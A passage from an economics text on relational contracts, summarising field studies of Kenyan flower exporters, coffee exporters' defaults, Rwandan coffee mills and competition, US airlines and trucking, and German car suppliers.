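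This lower bound is most informative in the week of Valentine's Day, when prices are about 40 per cent above normal and growers ship more flowers. Macchiavello and Morjaria also tested whether the bound equals the value of the relationship. If a pair already trades as much as trust allows, a 1 per cent higher price should reduce the quantity by about 1 per cent, so that the temptation stays the same. The data for that week were consistent with this, though the test cannot prove that every pair was at its limit. If the bound does equal the value, the average relationship was worth 384 per cent of weekly turnover, or nearly four weeks of sales.

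The method measures how much the parties would lose by cheating, but not whether the loss would come from separating or from trading on worse terms. A buyer that expected to lose its supplier could behave in exactly the same way before Valentine's Day as one that expected to keep the supplier on much worse terms. The estimate is therefore evidence that future trade deters cheating, but it cannot show that the parties would separate if one of them cheated.

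A supply shock provided a second test when violence after the 2007 Kenyan election prevented growers in some regions from harvesting all the flowers they had promised. They had to choose which buyers to disappoint. Growers were most reliable towards buyers they had known for a moderate time, even though the higher value of older relationships suggests that they should have served their oldest customers first.

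Macchiavello and Morjaria attribute this to reputation. A new relationship is not yet worth much, and in an old one the buyer has little left to learn about the grower's reliability. A relationship of intermediate age is already valuable, and the buyer is still learning how reliable the grower is. The standard model with a stationary contract does not include this learning or explain why relationships become more valuable as the parties continue to trade.

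Other industries also show that cooperation depends on future trade. Major US airlines outsource some routes to regional partners and rely on those partners' goodwill when bad weather forces them to swap landing slots. Gil, Kim and Zanarone (2022) found that after the 2008 financial crisis, the major airlines were more likely to stop outsourcing a route if their whole relationship with the partner had a low expected value.

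### When exporters break their promises

Most trade records show what firms delivered but not what they had promised. Blouin and Macchiavello (2019) had data on both for about 800 advance sales of coffee by more than 300 exporters in 21 developing countries. Some contracts fixed the price, while others tied it to the world price at the time of delivery. When the world price rises unexpectedly, only exporters with a fixed price are tempted to sell the coffee to somebody else.

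Blouin and Macchiavello separated unexpected price changes from expected ones by comparing the world price on delivery with the futures price when the contract was signed. Large unexpected increases led to more defaults on fixed-price contracts but not on contracts linked to the market price. They estimated that about half of all defaults were deliberate and not due to an inability to deliver.

Buyers were more likely to drop a supplier that had defaulted when prices had jumped. This is the closest the field evidence comes to showing buyers applying the exit rule. But they did not always do so. One buyer said in an interview that they usually accepted an exporter's request for a better price, because refusing to buy from the exporter again was "not always a good choice".

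The defaults are not a representative sample of breaches. Fixed prices are more common in older relationships, where the parties trust each other more. Newer partners tend to avoid the temptation to default by linking the price to the market. The coffee data are therefore better evidence of how buyers treat an established supplier that cheats than of how they would treat a new one.

In American road haulage, customers and carriers usually fix a price in advance, but a carrier can still turn down a load when it has a better offer. Harris and Nguyen (2021) found that customers used the threat of ending the relationship to discourage refusals, and that carriers cooperated more when future business was potentially worth more.

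### More competition among buyers

Rwandan coffee farmers often rely on a nearby mill for supplies, credit and later payments, and the mill relies on them to bring it their coffee. If another mill opens nearby, farmers have a better outside option and are more tempted to take help from one mill and sell to another. Competition also cuts the mills' profits, so they have less to lose by breaking their own promises.

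Comparing areas with many and few mills could be misleading, because investors may build mills where farming is already going well. Macchiavello and Morjaria therefore used an engineering model of where the land suits a mill in their 2021 study of about 200 mills. They compared mills whose own areas were equally suitable but whose surroundings differed in suitability. Good sites just outside a mill's area attract competitors without directly affecting how that mill operates.

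Mills that faced more competition had fewer relational arrangements with farmers, used less of their capacity and had higher costs. An additional competitor also reduced the total amount of coffee farmers sold to mills and left the farmers worse off. A better outside option can therefore hurt the people who have it if it destroys an arrangement that was worth more to them.

More competition sometimes goes with more trust. In the German car industry, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) found more competition among suppliers where manufacturers and suppliers trusted each other more. They explain that a manufacturer that expects to trade for longer can let more suppliers compete. Adding suppliers also doesn't give any one supplier a better alternative to its current buyer, whereas a new mill gives every farmer nearby another buyer.
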